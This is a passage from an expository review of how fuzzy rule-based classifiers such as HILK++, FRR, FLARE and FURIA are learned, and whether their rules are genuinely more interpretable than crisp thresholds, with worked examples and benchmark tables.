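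The researchers list 40 rules for CART and 132 for C4.5, another decision-tree program. If those figures are right, their own rule bases are far smaller. However, the figures are identical to averages they published earlier for a different collection of 40 datasets, so they may not describe these ten.

### Starting with long rules and shortening them

A program can also start with rules that are too long. In 1992, Wang and Mendel proposed turning each training case into a rule with a condition for every attribute. In *HILK++*, Alonso and Magdalena (2010) observed that such rules usually do well on the training cases but badly on new ones. Their own method put readability first at every stage.

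The program first trained an ordinary decision tree and kept the attributes that the tree used. The tree's splits also determined how many linguistic terms each attribute needed, so an attribute split at two thresholds received three terms. The program then discarded the thresholds and generated three strong fuzzy partitions for each attribute with that number of terms, one evenly spaced and two fitted to the data. It picked the partition that did best on at least two of three quality measures.

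Next, a rule learner wrote a first rule base, and the program simplified it. Alonso and Magdalena give an example with two attributes, each with five terms from "very low" to "very high":

| First attribute | Second attribute | Class |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | 1 |
| very high | high | 1 |
| low | medium | 2 |
| medium | medium | 2 |
| medium | very high | 2 |

The top two rules differed only in the first attribute, so the program merged them into "if the first attribute is high or very high and the second is high, the class is 1". It merged the two rules with "medium" for the second attribute in the same way, which left three rules. It could then delete a condition if accuracy did not fall by more than a set limit.

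To guide the merging, Alonso and Magdalena gave each condition a complexity of 2 minus the share of the attribute's terms that it accepts. They multiplied these values within each rule and added the products across rules. They chose multiplication because an online survey had suggested that perceived complexity does not grow in proportion to the number of conditions. In the original five rules, every condition accepts one term out of five and has a complexity of 1.8. Each rule therefore has a complexity of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, and the rule base has 16.2. A merged condition accepts two terms and has a complexity of 1.6, which brings the total for the three remaining rules to 9.

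Finally, the program shifted the peaks of the terms to improve accuracy. Each peak had to stay within its own interval, so the terms kept their order and still formed a strong partition. Alonso and Magdalena allowed fairly large shifts so that a term could move to an important value, such as normal body temperature, that evenly spaced terms had missed. In one run on the wine data, the method reduced the 13 attributes to two, with two words each. Someone still had to check that the words suited the final terms.

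FRRI, a program by Bollaert and colleagues, also starts with one long rule per training case and shortens it, but its conditions contain numbers instead of words. Each condition first requires a value "similar to" the one in the original case. If the program cannot drop the condition, it tries the looser "smaller than or similar to", then "greater than or similar to".

Two rules were enough to cover seven people from a diabetes dataset. One assigns class 0 if the first attribute is smaller than or similar to 0 and the second is smaller than or similar to 0.05. These values are rescaled, so a reader has to convert them back into medical measurements before judging the rule.

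On the 18 datasets, FRRI had an average balanced accuracy of 70.3 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent for FURIA, although FURIA had a slightly better average rank. FRRI used 105 rules on average, almost six times as many as FURIA, because it covers every training case and an unusual case may need its own rule. Covering every case probably also explains why FRRI did significantly better than the other programs on datasets with very rare classes.

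### Searching for a whole rule base at once

Choosing rules one by one can miss rules that work well only in combination. Genetic algorithms avoid this by scoring complete rule bases and recombining the best ones over many generations. The designer can keep the rule base short by capping the number and length of its rules or by penalizing them in the score. Leaving the fuzzy sets unchanged can keep the words in the rules meaningful.

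Genetic search was for many years the main way to train fuzzy rules, but it is slow. Alonso and Magdalena offered genetic tuning as an option for their final step. With 60 candidates and up to 600 generations, it could take about 36,000 evaluations just to position the terms. In the speed test in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, a genetic program took over 10,000 seconds on the largest dataset, while the greedy tree took less than 100.

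Gradient descent is a more direct way to improve a whole model. It calculates how a small change to each number in the model would affect the error, then adjusts all the numbers together to reduce it. This is hard to apply to the choice of word in a condition, because the word is either "low" or "medium" and cannot change by a small amount.

*Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* presents a program called FRR that uses weights to choose the parts of each rule. The designer sets the maximum number of rules and conditions, and the program defines the terms "low", "medium" and "high" for each attribute from the data before training. FRR then learns a weight for each term and, for each place in a rule, a weight for each attribute. The options with the highest weights make up the rule. FRR can also switch off a place, which shortens the rule. During training, options with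 lower weights can still contribute a little to the result, so their weights can rise until they replace the current choice. This contribution shrinks to zero by the end of training.

FRR produced six rules for a diabetes dataset. One is for patients with diabetes, "if the glucose level is high", and the other five are for patients without it, including "if the body mass index is low". The table shows averages over 40 datasets. RRL is a program that learns crisp rules by gradient descent.

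| Method | Accuracy (%) | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search for fuzzy rules | 70.5 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| FRR, single winner | 76.9 | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| FRR, additive | 78.0 | 32.3 | 1.3 |
| CART | 80.7 | 39.8 | 5.8 |
| RRL | 82.3 | 99.9 | 8.4 |
| Random forest | 85.9 | – | – |

FRR was clearly better than genetic search with the same words. The researchers also write in their abstract that it performs better than other explainable classifiers, but their results contradict this, since both CART and RRL were more accurate. FRR's rule base is much smaller, but its accuracy is about four to five percentage points lower.

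The words "low", "medium" and "high" apparently preserved nearly all the useful information in the attributes. When the researchers trained a neural network on only the degrees of these three words for each attribute, it reached 83.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.8 per cent for a neural network trained on the original numbers. The researchers suspect that the words limited FRR's accuracy, but this result suggests that a few short rules could not make full use of the information.

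### How FLARE scores a case

*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (November 2026) presents FLARE, a later method from two of the three researchers behind FRR. FLARE always uses an additive decision. Each class has a starting score, and each rule adds its points for that class, which can be negative, multiplied by the rule's matching degree. The matching degree is the product of up to three conditions.

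The paper's example uses a well-known dataset in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With two classes, only the difference between their scores matters, so each rule needs one number. A positive number favours the lower income. The person in the example is a 27-year-old woman with a master's degree who has never married and works 40 hours a week.

| Rule | Points | Matching degree | Contribution |
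|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | | −1.13 |
| relationship is "not in family" | +1.79 | 1.00 | +1.79 |
| age is young | +1.13 | 0.92 | +1.04 |
| age is young or younger, never married, and hours are fairly high or lower | +0.87 | 0.92 | +0.80 |
| education is postgraduate | −0.73 | 1.00 | −0.73 |
| sex is female | +0.33 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| hours are low or lower | +1.16 | 0.19 | +0.22 |
| age is young adult | +0.47 | 0.08 | +0.04 |
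| 28 other rules | | at most 0.10 | about +0.5 |
| Total | | | +2.85 |

The total is positive, so the model predicts an income of at most $50,000. Anyone can check the calculation and see that her degree counted against the prediction, but not by enough to change it.

### How FLARE learns its words and conditions

In its standard version, FLARE divides each numerical attribute into seven trapezoidal terms that form a strong partition. At first, the seven flat tops and the six slopes between them each cover the same number of training cases. Training then lengthens some of these 13 segments and shortens others, but none can disappear. Because a value's membership degrees always add up to 1, the program can also add the degrees of neighbouring terms to form conditions such as "medium or lower".

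The terms therefore stay in order and cover the whole scale. Unless the designer has better names, they are named only by position, from "very low" to "very high", and nothing ensures that "high" matches what a user would call high. For an attribute with more than 32 categories, such as a long list of product codes, FLARE learns groups of categories instead, so a condition may require the code to be A, F or G.

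FLARE chooses the attribute and term for each condition by weight, much as FRR does. Suppose a condition requires amber colour because "amber" has a weight of 0.9 and "black" has 0.7. Raising the weight of "black" to 0.71 would not change the rule or its output. An ordinary gradient would therefore be zero, and the program could not use it to learn which word to prefer.

FLARE solves this with gradient grafting, a technique from RRL. In the forward pass, which calculates the scores, the condition is "the colour is amber". In the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, the program treats the condition as a blend of all the colour terms. If the rule should have matched a stout better, the weight of "black" rises and may eventually overtake that of "amber". The blend starts broad and narrows as training proceeds, although it temporarily widens twice.

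Using the actual rules in the forward pass improves the results. When the researchers used blends in both passes and picked the winning words only at the end, the results were about eight points worse on a 100-point scale, because the final rules differed from the model they had trained.

Gradient training also works best with short rules. In a rule with several conditions, a training case changes each condition only to the degree that the others hold, and if two conditions are completely false, it changes none of them. FLARE therefore gives most of its rules a single condition. If a longer rule stops learning altogether, FLARE resets it at random.

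### Accuracy compared with other models

The full version of FLARE averages eight models with 120 rules each. In each model, 100 rules have one condition and the other 20 have up to three. The small version is a single model with at most 40 rules. After training, it has 33 rules on average, with an average of 1.4 conditions each.

The researchers tested both versions on two collections of datasets. For the 42 datasets from OpenML-CC18, they report macro-F1. A class's F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the class's members and rarely applies its label to anything else, and macro-F1 averages this score over all classes. For the 30 two-class tasks in TabArena, they report the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. TabArena also has eight tasks with more than two classes, and the last column gives each method's average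 rank over all 38 tasks, where lower is better.

| Method | CC18 macro-F1 | TabArena AUC | TabArena mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 78.78 | 0.850 | 1.61 |
| EBM | 77.86 | 0.844 | 3.29 |
| Random forest | 77.80 | 0.828 | 6.53 |
| FLARE | 77.67 | 0.825 | 6.63 |
| RuleFit | 74.40 | 0.817 | 7.97 |
| FLARE, small version | 74.00 | 0.794 | 9.79 |
| Logistic regression | 73.72 | 0.817 | 7.55 |
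| CART | 73.48 | 0.668 | 16.24 |
| RRL | 69.99 | 0.767 | 11.82 |

FLARE performed about as well as a random forest on both collections. CatBoost, which adds up many decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, was about one point better on CC18 and clearly better on TabArena. Of the other programs that learn rules by gradient descent, RRL came closest to FLARE on CC18, but it was 7.69 points behind and did not beat FLARE on any dataset. However, RRL is a fairly weak baseline here, since RuleFit, which combines rules with a weighted sum, and even CART scored higher than RRL.

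The comparison with EBM is more informative because people can read EBM too. Like the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, it is a sum of graphs for single attributes and pairs of attributes. EBM matched FLARE on CC18 and had the lower error on 37 of the 38 TabArena tasks, so accuracy alone gives people who want a model they can inspect little reason to choose fuzzy rules. FLARE's advantage would have to come from its words, or from the small number of rules in its small version. The tabular tests also include no other fuzzy rule learner, so they do not show how much FLARE improves on FURIA or FRR.

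FLARE scored 77.67 with settings tuned for each CC18 dataset and 77.24 with standard settings. The second score is the fairer one to compare with the untuned small version. The next table uses standard settings throughout and counts identical rules only once.

| Models × maximum rules | Different rules kept | CC18 macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 20 | 18 | 72.04 |
| 1 × 40 (small version) | 33 | 74.00 |
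| 1 × 120 | 67 | 74.94 |
| 1 × 500 | 163 | 75.06 |
| 8 × 31 | 107 | 76.25 |
| 8 × 120 (full version) | 269 | 77.24 |

A single model gains almost two points between 18 and 33 rules, but hardly anything beyond 67. Further improvement requires averaging several models. A designer who wants people to read the rules could reasonably stop at about 33, since using eight times as many adds only 3.24 points.

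FLARE can also classify images from the concept scores of a concept bottleneck model. The table shows each classifier's macro-F1 when trained on these scores.

| Task | FLARE | Logistic regression | Best other rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species, 112 concepts | 43.9 | 43.6 | 38.5 |
| 717 types of scene, 102 concepts | 12.4 | 10.9 | 7.1 |
| 5 groups of skin diagnoses, 12 concepts | 45.4 | 36.5 | 31.8 |

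When the classifiers learned from the correct concept labels instead, FLARE fell slightly behind logistic regression on the birds, and its score for the skin diagnoses dropped to 35.1, compared with 39.5 for logistic regression and 36.7 for RRL. Surprisingly, FLARE did ten points better on the skin images after learning from the network's imperfect scores. This may be because it learned to allow for the network's typical mistakes, since the test images were also scored by that network. If so, some of its rules would describe the network's errors as well as the patients' skin.

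The researchers also tried FLARE on networks of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. For these networks, a condition can use "some", "many" or "most" to specify how many of an item's neighbours have a given property. FLARE came close to the accuracy of specialised neural networks on one collection of papers (78.0 per cent against 79.1) but was far behind on another (57.0 per cent against 70.9).

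### Weights and the choice of rules

The researchers found that rule weights affect accuracy more than the search for good rules does. They fitted new weights to the rules that four published gradient-trained programs had learned on CC18. RRL improved from 67.0 with its standard settings to 71.3. The other three improved by 0.8 to 3.1 points, although one of these gains was not statistically significant.

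They then generated 30 random decision trees, without searching for useful conditions, and fitted weights to the leaves. This scored 72.2, more than any of the four programs scored even with their new weights. FLARE gave a similar result. A single model with 100 random one-condition rules scored 71.3 after learning the weights, and searching for better conditions added only 2.4 points.

These controls had many rules, up to 960 leaves for the random trees. With enough random rules, some will be useful, and fitting the weights can pick these out. The choice of rules made a larger difference when both sets were the same size. The rules from the four programs then scored 5 to 14 points higher than random ones, with new weights for both. Searching for rules was also essential for one collection of scientific papers, where the attributes are thousands of words. A random combination of rare words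 hardly ever occurs, so searching raised accuracy from 45.0 to 70.6 per cent in one version of the test. The finding therefore probably applies least to rule bases small enough to read, where every rule has to be useful.

An accurate model may also contain the wrong rules. The researchers created four artificial tasks in which a known combination of concepts defines each class. Every version of FLARE achieved a perfect score, with or without searching. But with searching, the rules in a version with eight models exactly matched only 90 per cent of the combinations, and without it they matched 42 per cent. For a single model, the figures were 46 and 8 per cent.

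### Reading a single rule

In an additive model, a rule's points show what it contributes alongside all the other rules, so they can be misleading when read alone. In the income model, the two rules with the largest points in absolute value are "capital gain is very high", with −3.94, and "capital gain is high", with +3.42. The second seems to mean that large investment profits are a sign of a low income. There may be a real pattern behind it, since FLARE's term "high" could cover quite modest sums. To find out, a reader needs the numeric definitions of both terms and the points of the other rules about capital gains.

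Grouping the rules by attribute makes them easier to understand. Of the 35 rules in the income model, 27 have a single condition, and together the rules about one attribute amount to a graph like those in EBM. The longer rules are harder to group. One applies to people from Scotland with little education and fairly high capital gains, which presumably describes very few people in the data. A reader might want to delete it, but should first check how the predictions change.

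An explanation of one decision could list only the rules that contributed most. The researchers tested this by making the model ignore the other rules. When it used only the ten largest contributions, macro-F1 fell by about one point on average (0.3 points on datasets with two classes and 2.4 on those with more). When it used only the five largest, macro-F1 fell by 3.2 points. A list of ten rules is therefore usually a good account of a decision between two classes, while a list of five more often omits a rule that affects the result.

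Tasks with many classes also require more numbers. A traditional fuzzy rule names one class, but in a test on four datasets, restricting FLARE to such rules lowered performance by 5 to 28 points on those with more than two classes. Each FLARE rule therefore has a number for every class, which counts for or against that class. For the eight beer styles, a rule about amber colour would have eight numbers, and a rule base with 33 rules would have 264.

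The full version can still be written as one additive rule base, because an average of weighted sums is a weighted sum and all eight models define the words in the same way. But it has up to 960 rules, with 269 different ones in a typical case, so hardly anyone could read all of it. People might read the small version, which on CC18 is about as accurate as RuleFit, CART and logistic regression, but not as accurate as a random forest.

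The researchers acknowledge that they measured neither how well people understand the rules nor how much the rules change when training starts from different random numbers. FLARE's average score hardly changed between runs, but the rules could still differ. Two analysts who train the small version on the same data could get equally accurate models but draw different explanations from them.

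## What fuzziness changes compared with sharp thresholds

Crisp rules can also be short and use readable attributes, so fuzzy sets need some other advantage over plain thresholds. Supporters usually argue that fuzzy sets make the boundaries between classes gradual, require fewer rules, attach a degree of confidence to every decision, and bring the rules closer to ordinary language. Each claim has some merit, but a design that secures one of these benefits often weakens another.

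### Gradual boundaries

Crisp rules switch abruptly from one class to another, which Hühn and Hüllermeier, in *FURIA*, consider unintuitive. They would expect a rule's support for a class to fade towards the edge of the region the rule covers. But they admit that the boundary becomes sharp again when the classifier has to choose a single class.

Suppose a classifier has only two rules, one assigning straw-coloured beers to lager and the other assigning amber beers to IPA. With the experts' triangles, "straw" and "amber" cross at a colour of 9.25, so a beer with a colour of 9.2 is classified as a lager and one with a colour of 9.3 as an IPA. A sharp threshold at 9.25 would give the same results. The fuzzy version only adds the degrees of membership, 0.51 for one word and 0.49 for the other, which show that the decision was close.

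Fuzzy rules produce gradual changes when their output is a number. If one rule sets a heater to high power in a cold room and another sets it to low power in a warm room, a room that is half cold and half warm gets medium power. A classifier that labels beers can't blend its outputs this way, because there is no midpoint between a lager and an IPA. Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, points out that classification loses much of this blending because evaluating the rules usually means finding the best match.

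Fuzziness can change the shape of a boundary. On a plot of colour against bitterness, a crisp rule covers a rectangle, whereas the boundary between two competing fuzzy rules can slant. Hühn and Hüllermeier measured how much fuzziness improves accuracy. Their fuzzy rule learner, FURIA, differs from the crisp rule learner RIPPER in several ways, so they also built a version of FURIA that adjusts its thresholds similarly but keeps them sharp. Over 45 datasets, FURIA was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than RIPPER, but only 0.4 points more accurate than its crisp version. Most of the improvement therefore came from the other changes, such as learning rules for every class and loosening rules when none covers a case.

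The fuzzy version did better on 38 of the 45 datasets, so its advantage is fairly consistent, though small. The largest gain was 3.6 points, on a vowel-recognition task with 11 classes. The crisp version did better on seven datasets, six of which have only two classes, and Hühn and Hüllermeier suggest that flexible boundaries help most when there are many classes to separate. However, FURIA's rules do not share a vocabulary, so these results are only weak evidence about rules that use terms like "amber".

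### When the slopes make no difference

Casalino and colleagues studied classifiers whose rules draw on a shared set of terms. They assumed strong fuzzy partitions, with the minimum used to combine a rule's conditions and a single winning rule choosing the class. They also assumed that every rule has one term for each attribute and that no two rules have the same conditions. Under these assumptions, they proved that changing the slopes of the fuzzy sets cannot change the class of a case that some rule matches to a degree above 0.5, as long as neighbouring terms still cross at the same points.

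A rule with a matching degree above 0.5 beats every other rule. A rule's matching degree is the degree of its worst-fitting condition, so all of this rule's conditions hold to more than 0.5. Any other rule must have a different term for at least one attribute. The degrees of all the terms for that attribute add up to 1, and the first rule's term has more than 0.5, so the other rule's term has less than 0.5. The other rule's matching degree is therefore also below 0.5.

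The slopes don't affect these decisions because a term has a degree above 0.5 exactly when the value lies between the points where the term crosses its neighbours. "Amber" crosses its neighbours at colours of 9.25 and 18.6, and "medium-high" crosses its neighbours at bitternesses of 33.4 and 145. The made-up rules assign straw beers with low-medium bitterness to lager and amber beers with medium-high bitterness to IPA. Every beer inside both of the IPA rule's ranges is an IPA whatever the slopes, so a crisp rule with those four numbers would make the same decisions there. The same is true when the rules multiply their terms' degrees, since inside these ranges each of the IPA rule's terms fits better than any other term for the same attribute. It is not true for weighted rules or additive decisions, so a weight or a second lager rule could turn the earlier example beer into a lager although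 it matched the IPA rule to 0.59.

Slopes can change the classification of a case that no rule matches above 0.5. A beer with a colour of 10 and a bitterness of 32 is mostly amber and mostly low-medium, a combination that neither rule has. It matches the lager rule to 0.41 and the IPA rule to 0.40, so it is classified as a lager. If the edges between "straw" and "amber" were twice as steep, with the same crossing point, the beer would be straw only to a degree of 0.31 and would be classified as an IPA. The crisp versions of the two rules would leave it unclassified.

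Fuzziness therefore fills the gaps between rules in this kind of classifier. A full grid has no gaps because it has a rule for every combination of terms, so it gives the same class as a crisp grid except for cases that lie exactly on a crossing point.

Casalino and colleagues tested the practical effect on eight synthetic datasets, each with two attributes and two or three classes. They used one program to fix the crossing points, then set the slopes in five ways, using three rules of thumb and two searches for the most accurate slopes. All five methods were equally accurate on four datasets. On the other four, the best and worst methods differed by 0.25, 1.0, 3.0 and 6.2 percentage points. The largest gap came from one rule of thumb that scored 62.4 per cent while the other methods scored between 68.0 and 68.6. Searching for better slopes raised accuracy by at most one percentage point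 over the best rule of thumb, so the position of the crossing points seems to matter much more than the slopes.

Two attributes make an easy test, though, because with three terms each they have only nine combinations, and a handful of rules can cover most of the cases. Ten full-length rules would cover only ten of the 80 combinations for the beers, and a tiny fraction of those for the 13 wine measurements. Casalino and colleagues expect most cases to fall inside the boxes if the learning program has captured the structure of the data, but that is harder with many attributes.

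### Rules that leave attributes out

The requirement that every rule uses every attribute is a more serious limit, because readable rules usually leave most attributes out. Here are two rules that have no attribute in common:

- If X1 is low, the class is A.
- If X2 is high, the class is B.

Suppose X1 is low to a degree of 0.9 and X2 is high to a degree of 0.8. The first rule wins, so the class is A. Doubling the steepness of the edge of "high" around the same crossing point, where the degree is 0.5, also doubles the distance of X2's degree from 0.5. That distance grows from 0.3 to 0.6, which would give a degree of 1.1, so the degree is capped at 1. Because 1 is greater than 0.9, the second rule now wins and the class changes to B.

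Both rules matched above 0.5 from the start, which the proof shows is impossible for full-length rules. The proof relies on the two rules having different terms for the same attribute, because only then does a high degree for one term force a low degree for the other. X1 and X2 are separate attributes, so both conditions can hold fully at once.

This affects most of the short rule bases in the benchmarks. The program FRR, for example, averaged 1.9 conditions per rule on datasets with up to 85 attributes. Slopes can have a larger effect on such rules than Casalino and colleagues found, but that isn't necessarily an advantage. In the example, the designer's choice of slope determined the class, although the rules' wording stayed the same. A designer who picked the slope by convention would have no good reason to prefer A to B.

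### A degree of confidence

Casalino and colleagues conclude that, for explanation, fuzziness is worthwhile in their kind of classifier only if the user also gets an explanation of the decision's confidence level. Without one, the user mostly gets the same classes that crisp thresholds would give, but with more complicated definitions of the words.

They propose two measures from possibility theory, a way of reasoning about uncertainty without probabilities. The possibility of a class is the highest matching degree among its rules. Its certainty is 1 minus the highest possibility of any other class, so a class is more certain when the alternatives are less possible. For the beer with a colour of 10 and a bitterness of 32, lager has a possibility of 0.41. The highest possibility among the other classes is 0.40, so the certainty of lager is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The certainty that the beer is not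 a lager is 1 − 0.41 = 0.59.

These numbers contradict each other. Nothing should be more certain than it is possible, and the beer should not be both fairly certain to be a lager and about equally certain not to be one. Casalino and colleagues show that such contradictions arise when every rule matches below 0.5, and they advise designers to avoid this. A milder contradiction can also occur inside the boxes. The beer with a bitterness of 35 matches the IPA rule to 0.59 and the lager rule to 0.38, which gives IPA a possibility of 0.59 but a certainty of 0.62. The two measures are perhaps most useful as a warning that the rule base has no good rule for a case. A decision tree would assign the same beer to a leaf without any such warning.

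A matching degree is also easy to mistake for a probability. Hüllermeier (2015), in *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?*, complains that papers on fuzzy learning often don't make clear what a membership degree means or what kind of uncertainty it captures. He also asks how anyone could check a fuzzy prediction against data. If a classifier gives each beer in a group a 59 per cent probability of being an IPA, we can check whether about 59 per cent of them are, but we can't test a matching degree of 0.59 this way. If a third of the beers that fully matched the IPA rule belonged to other styles, a beer with a full match would still have a one in three chance of not being an IPA.

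With crisp rules, the share of training cases that a rule classifies correctly estimates its reliability, and the distance between a measurement and the nearest threshold shows how close the decision was. Fuzzy sets have the modest advantage of putting these distances on one scale. A reader can compare a degree of 0.59 for colour with one of 0.62 for bitterness, but not 0.75 colour units with 1.6 bitterness units. The comparison is informative only if the slopes of the fuzzy sets are justified. Casalino and colleagues suggest basing the degrees on something in the data, such as similarity to a typical example, so that an explanation can include where they come from.

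Degrees of membership are probably most useful for ranking cases. Suppose a clinic can examine only 20 of 200 patients and wants those at highest risk. An ordinary decision tree gives everyone in a leaf the same score, which produces many ties. Hüllermeier, though generally sceptical, mentions the finer scores of fuzzy trees as a possible benefit here. In *An Analysis of the FURIA Algorithm for Fuzzy Rule Induction*, Hühn and Hüllermeier (2010) consider the fuzzy approach even more appealing for ranking than for classification.

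### Fewer rules

The evidence is mixed on whether fuzzy rule bases are smaller than sharp ones. In Hühn and Hüllermeier's tests, FURIA averaged 25.4 rules with 2.5 conditions each, compared with 15.5 rules and 1.7 conditions for RIPPER. The greedy program in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* was as accurate as RIPPER with about two-thirds as many rules. But it has a built-in limit on the number of rules, so its rule base may be smaller because of that limit rather than the fuzzy sets.

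Counting rules may also be misleading, because part of a fuzzy rule base's decision depends on comparing the degrees to which its rules apply. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues made this comparison explicit by converting fuzzy rules into crisp rules that classify every case the same way as the fuzzy ones. In their three-rule example, low values of the first attribute mean class 0, high values of the second mean class 1, and high values of the first mean class 2.

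On the first attribute, "low" applies fully up to 1.12 and fades to zero at 4.96, where "high" begins. On the second, "high" begins at 1.19 and applies fully from 3.88. The points 4.96 and 1.19 divide all cases into four regions, according to which rules match to any degree.

| First attribute | Second attribute | Class |
|---|---|---|
| below 4.96 | up to 1.19 | 0 |
| below 4.96 | above 1.19 | 0 if the first is more "low" than the second is "high", otherwise 1 |
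| above 4.96 | above 1.19 | 1 if the second is more "high" than the first, otherwise 2 |
| above 4.96 | up to 1.19 | 2 |

Only one rule matches in the top and bottom rows, so each needs one crisp rule. The middle rows need two each, one for each possible winner, which makes six in total.

Four of these six rules are crisp only in that they are either true or false. They still compare membership degrees, and ordinary thresholds cannot fully replace that comparison. Where both "low" and "high" are partly true in the second row, the class is 1 if the second attribute is greater than 4.66 minus 0.70 times the first. Rules with one threshold per condition can only approximate this sloping boundary in steps. When the researchers trained a decision tree with at most six leaves on the same data, it had to divide class 1 among three separate regions, whereas the fuzzy version covers the class with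 a single short rule.

However, two of the three fuzzy rules can contradict each other, which someone who reads only the sentences might never notice. A case with the values 1 and 4 is fully "low" on the first attribute and fully "high" on the second. The rules for class 0 and class 1 then both match to degree 1, and the classifier has to break the tie arbitrarily.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly. If i fuzzy rules can match a case at the same time, the conversion may need i crisp rules for that combination. Adding this up over every combination of N rules gives at most

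N · 2^(N−1)

crisp rules. The limit is 12 for three fuzzy rules, 5,120 for ten and more than ten million for twenty. Real rule bases stay below it, partly because some rules can never match together, such as those that require "low" and "high" for the same attribute in the example.

Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues counted the crisp equivalents for five datasets. The table shows the results for three terms per attribute and at most ten fuzzy rules, followed by the results for two ordinary crisp learners.

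| Dataset | Fuzzy rules | Crisp equivalents | RIPPER rules | Decision tree rules | Accuracy: fuzzy / RIPPER / tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 6 | 69 | 2 | 13 | 89 / 86 / 86 |
| Iris | 5 | 16 | 3 | 6 | 98 / 94 / 94 |
| Magic | 6 | 143 | 27 | 1,336 | 81 / 85 / 81 |
| Vehicle | 8 | 686 | 16 | 94 | 44 / 68 / 68 |
| Australian | 5 | 63 | 4 | 58 | 82 / 86 / 82 |

For appendicitis, the six fuzzy rules are equivalent to 69 crisp ones, while RIPPER uses only two rules and is three points less accurate. That difference is small for a dataset of 106 people, and most readers would surely prefer the two rules. If each crisp rule must also cover a simple box, the number of crisp rules rises to 501 for appendicitis and 104,102 for the vehicle data. The case for fuzzy rules is stronger on the magic data, where six of them matched the accuracy of a decision tree with 1,336 rules, although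 RIPPER was more accurate than both with 27.

Classifiers with the same number of fuzzy rules can differ greatly in detail. Five fuzzy rules are equivalent to 16 crisp rules on the iris data and 63 on the Australian data. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues therefore propose using the number of equivalent crisp rules to measure complexity when choosing between fuzzy classifiers. With five terms per attribute instead of three, their program found three fuzzy rules for the Australian data, equivalent to four crisp rules. These were 86 per cent accurate, the same as RIPPER with four rules.

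The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fuzzy rules. The conversion writes separate crisp rules for every combination of matching rules, even if they all predict the same class, so an editor could merge some of the 69. It also covers combinations that may not occur in any real patient. RIPPER's count, however, understates a little how hard its rules are to read. They form an ordered list, and Hühn and Hüllermeier point out that each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. A reader of the last rule in a list of 27 has to keep the other 26 in mind.

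The fuzzy form is compact for a reader following one decision, who needs only the winning rule and its closest competitors. It hides complexity from a reader who wants to predict the class of any case or check the whole rule base for dangerous mistakes, because both tasks require all the comparisons between rules, which the written rules leave out.

### The "myth of interpretability"

Hüllermeier, who helped develop FURIA, has made the most direct criticism of the claim that fuzzy rules are close to ordinary language, calling it a myth in both of his essays. He accepts that fuzzy logic can help people build interpretable models, but argues that fuzzy models learned from data are no easier to interpret than other models, and often harder. He thinks many researchers equate "fuzzy" with "linguistic" and "linguistic" with "interpretable". They rarely examine a learned model closely, and at best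 calculate an interpretability score that looks more objective than it is.

Hüllermeier thinks the good reputation of fuzzy rules comes from the time when experts wrote them. In his example from the textile industry, an expert described how the colour of dyed polyester depends on temperature, time and dye concentration. One of her eight rules is that the colour yield is very high if the temperature and the concentration are both high. Such a model is understandable because it is small and close to what the expert already had in mind. When a program learns the rules, people have to understand a model they didn't write, and it is not guaranteed to be small or close to how they think.

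He also objects that rules are not always clearer than formulas. Doctors care about interpretability, yet their standard tool is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. They like it because each weight has a clear meaning, such as how strongly smoking affects the risk of lung cancer. Some benchmark results support him. In *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*, a linear model was 82.2 per cent accurate over 40 datasets, compared with 76.9 per cent for FRR's short rules. FLARE's small version later matched logistic regression on one of two benchmark collections.

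Hüllermeier also makes the common complaint that an accurate model may need hundreds of rules, though he acknowledges that large decision trees have the same fault. He blames the flat structure of rule bases in particular, because each rule describes only a small part of the data and cannot build on the others. A designer could split the task into stages, for example by combining two attributes into an intermediate result and then combining that with a third. But such systems are hard to design, and he warns that they may be even less interpretable. An intermediate result without a familiar name would raise the same difficulty as PCA's weighted sums.

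Developers have answered the complaint about hundreds of rules by setting strict limits on size, as in FRR and the greedy program, but the effect on accuracy varies widely between tasks. In *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, the greedy program's short rules were 94.4 per cent accurate on the wine data, compared with 89.9 per cent for CART. On a dataset of animals in seven groups, they were 77.2 per cent accurate, compared with 95.1 per cent for CART. Most of the animal attributes are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animal has feathers, so there was little for gradual words to describe.

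The flat structure may also matter less than Hüllermeier feared, at least for standard tables of data. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* reports that, in tests of FLARE's components, adding 20 rules with up to two conditions to 100 one-condition rules raised the score by a statistically insignificant 0.44 points.

Hüllermeier's remaining objections concern the words. If a program derives the fuzzy sets from data, they depend on which cases are in the sample, and a few extreme values can shift them. The program also adjusts them for accuracy, not for meaning. Real measurements don't usually fall into groups that correspond to words, either. The ages of a population, for example, do not form three separate clusters to label "young", "middle-aged" and "old".

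A word can also be less informative than a number. Hüllermeier's example is a rule for iris flowers with the condition "petal length is medium", which means nothing to anyone but a botanist. "Petal length is between 3.5 and 5.1" is clear to everybody, even if the sharp limits seem unnatural. A designer can print the numbers next to the word, but a reader who needs them to understand the rule gains little from the word. In earlier work, Hühn and Hüllermeier did not think that soft edges made rules noticeably harder to read, since one can say that a rule holds fully up to 5, fades out between 5 and 8, and does not apply beyond that.

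The best reply to these objections is to let experts define the terms and keep them fixed during training, as with the colour words for beer. The meanings of the words then don't depend on the training sample. Both FRR and the greedy program accept such terms. Alonso and colleagues ask designers to take this kind of care over words.

However, the benchmark tests of these two programs used terms that the researchers calculated from the training data, the practice Hüllermeier criticises. The published accuracy figures therefore do not show how well the programs would perform with terms that experts chose for their meaning.

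## Whether explanations in fuzzy rules are faithful to the model

An explanation of a single decision can mislead even when fuzzy rules are the classifier, because a program usually writes the explanation from only one or two of the rules. If the rules only imitate another model, they may also misrepresent that model.

### From a rule to a sentence

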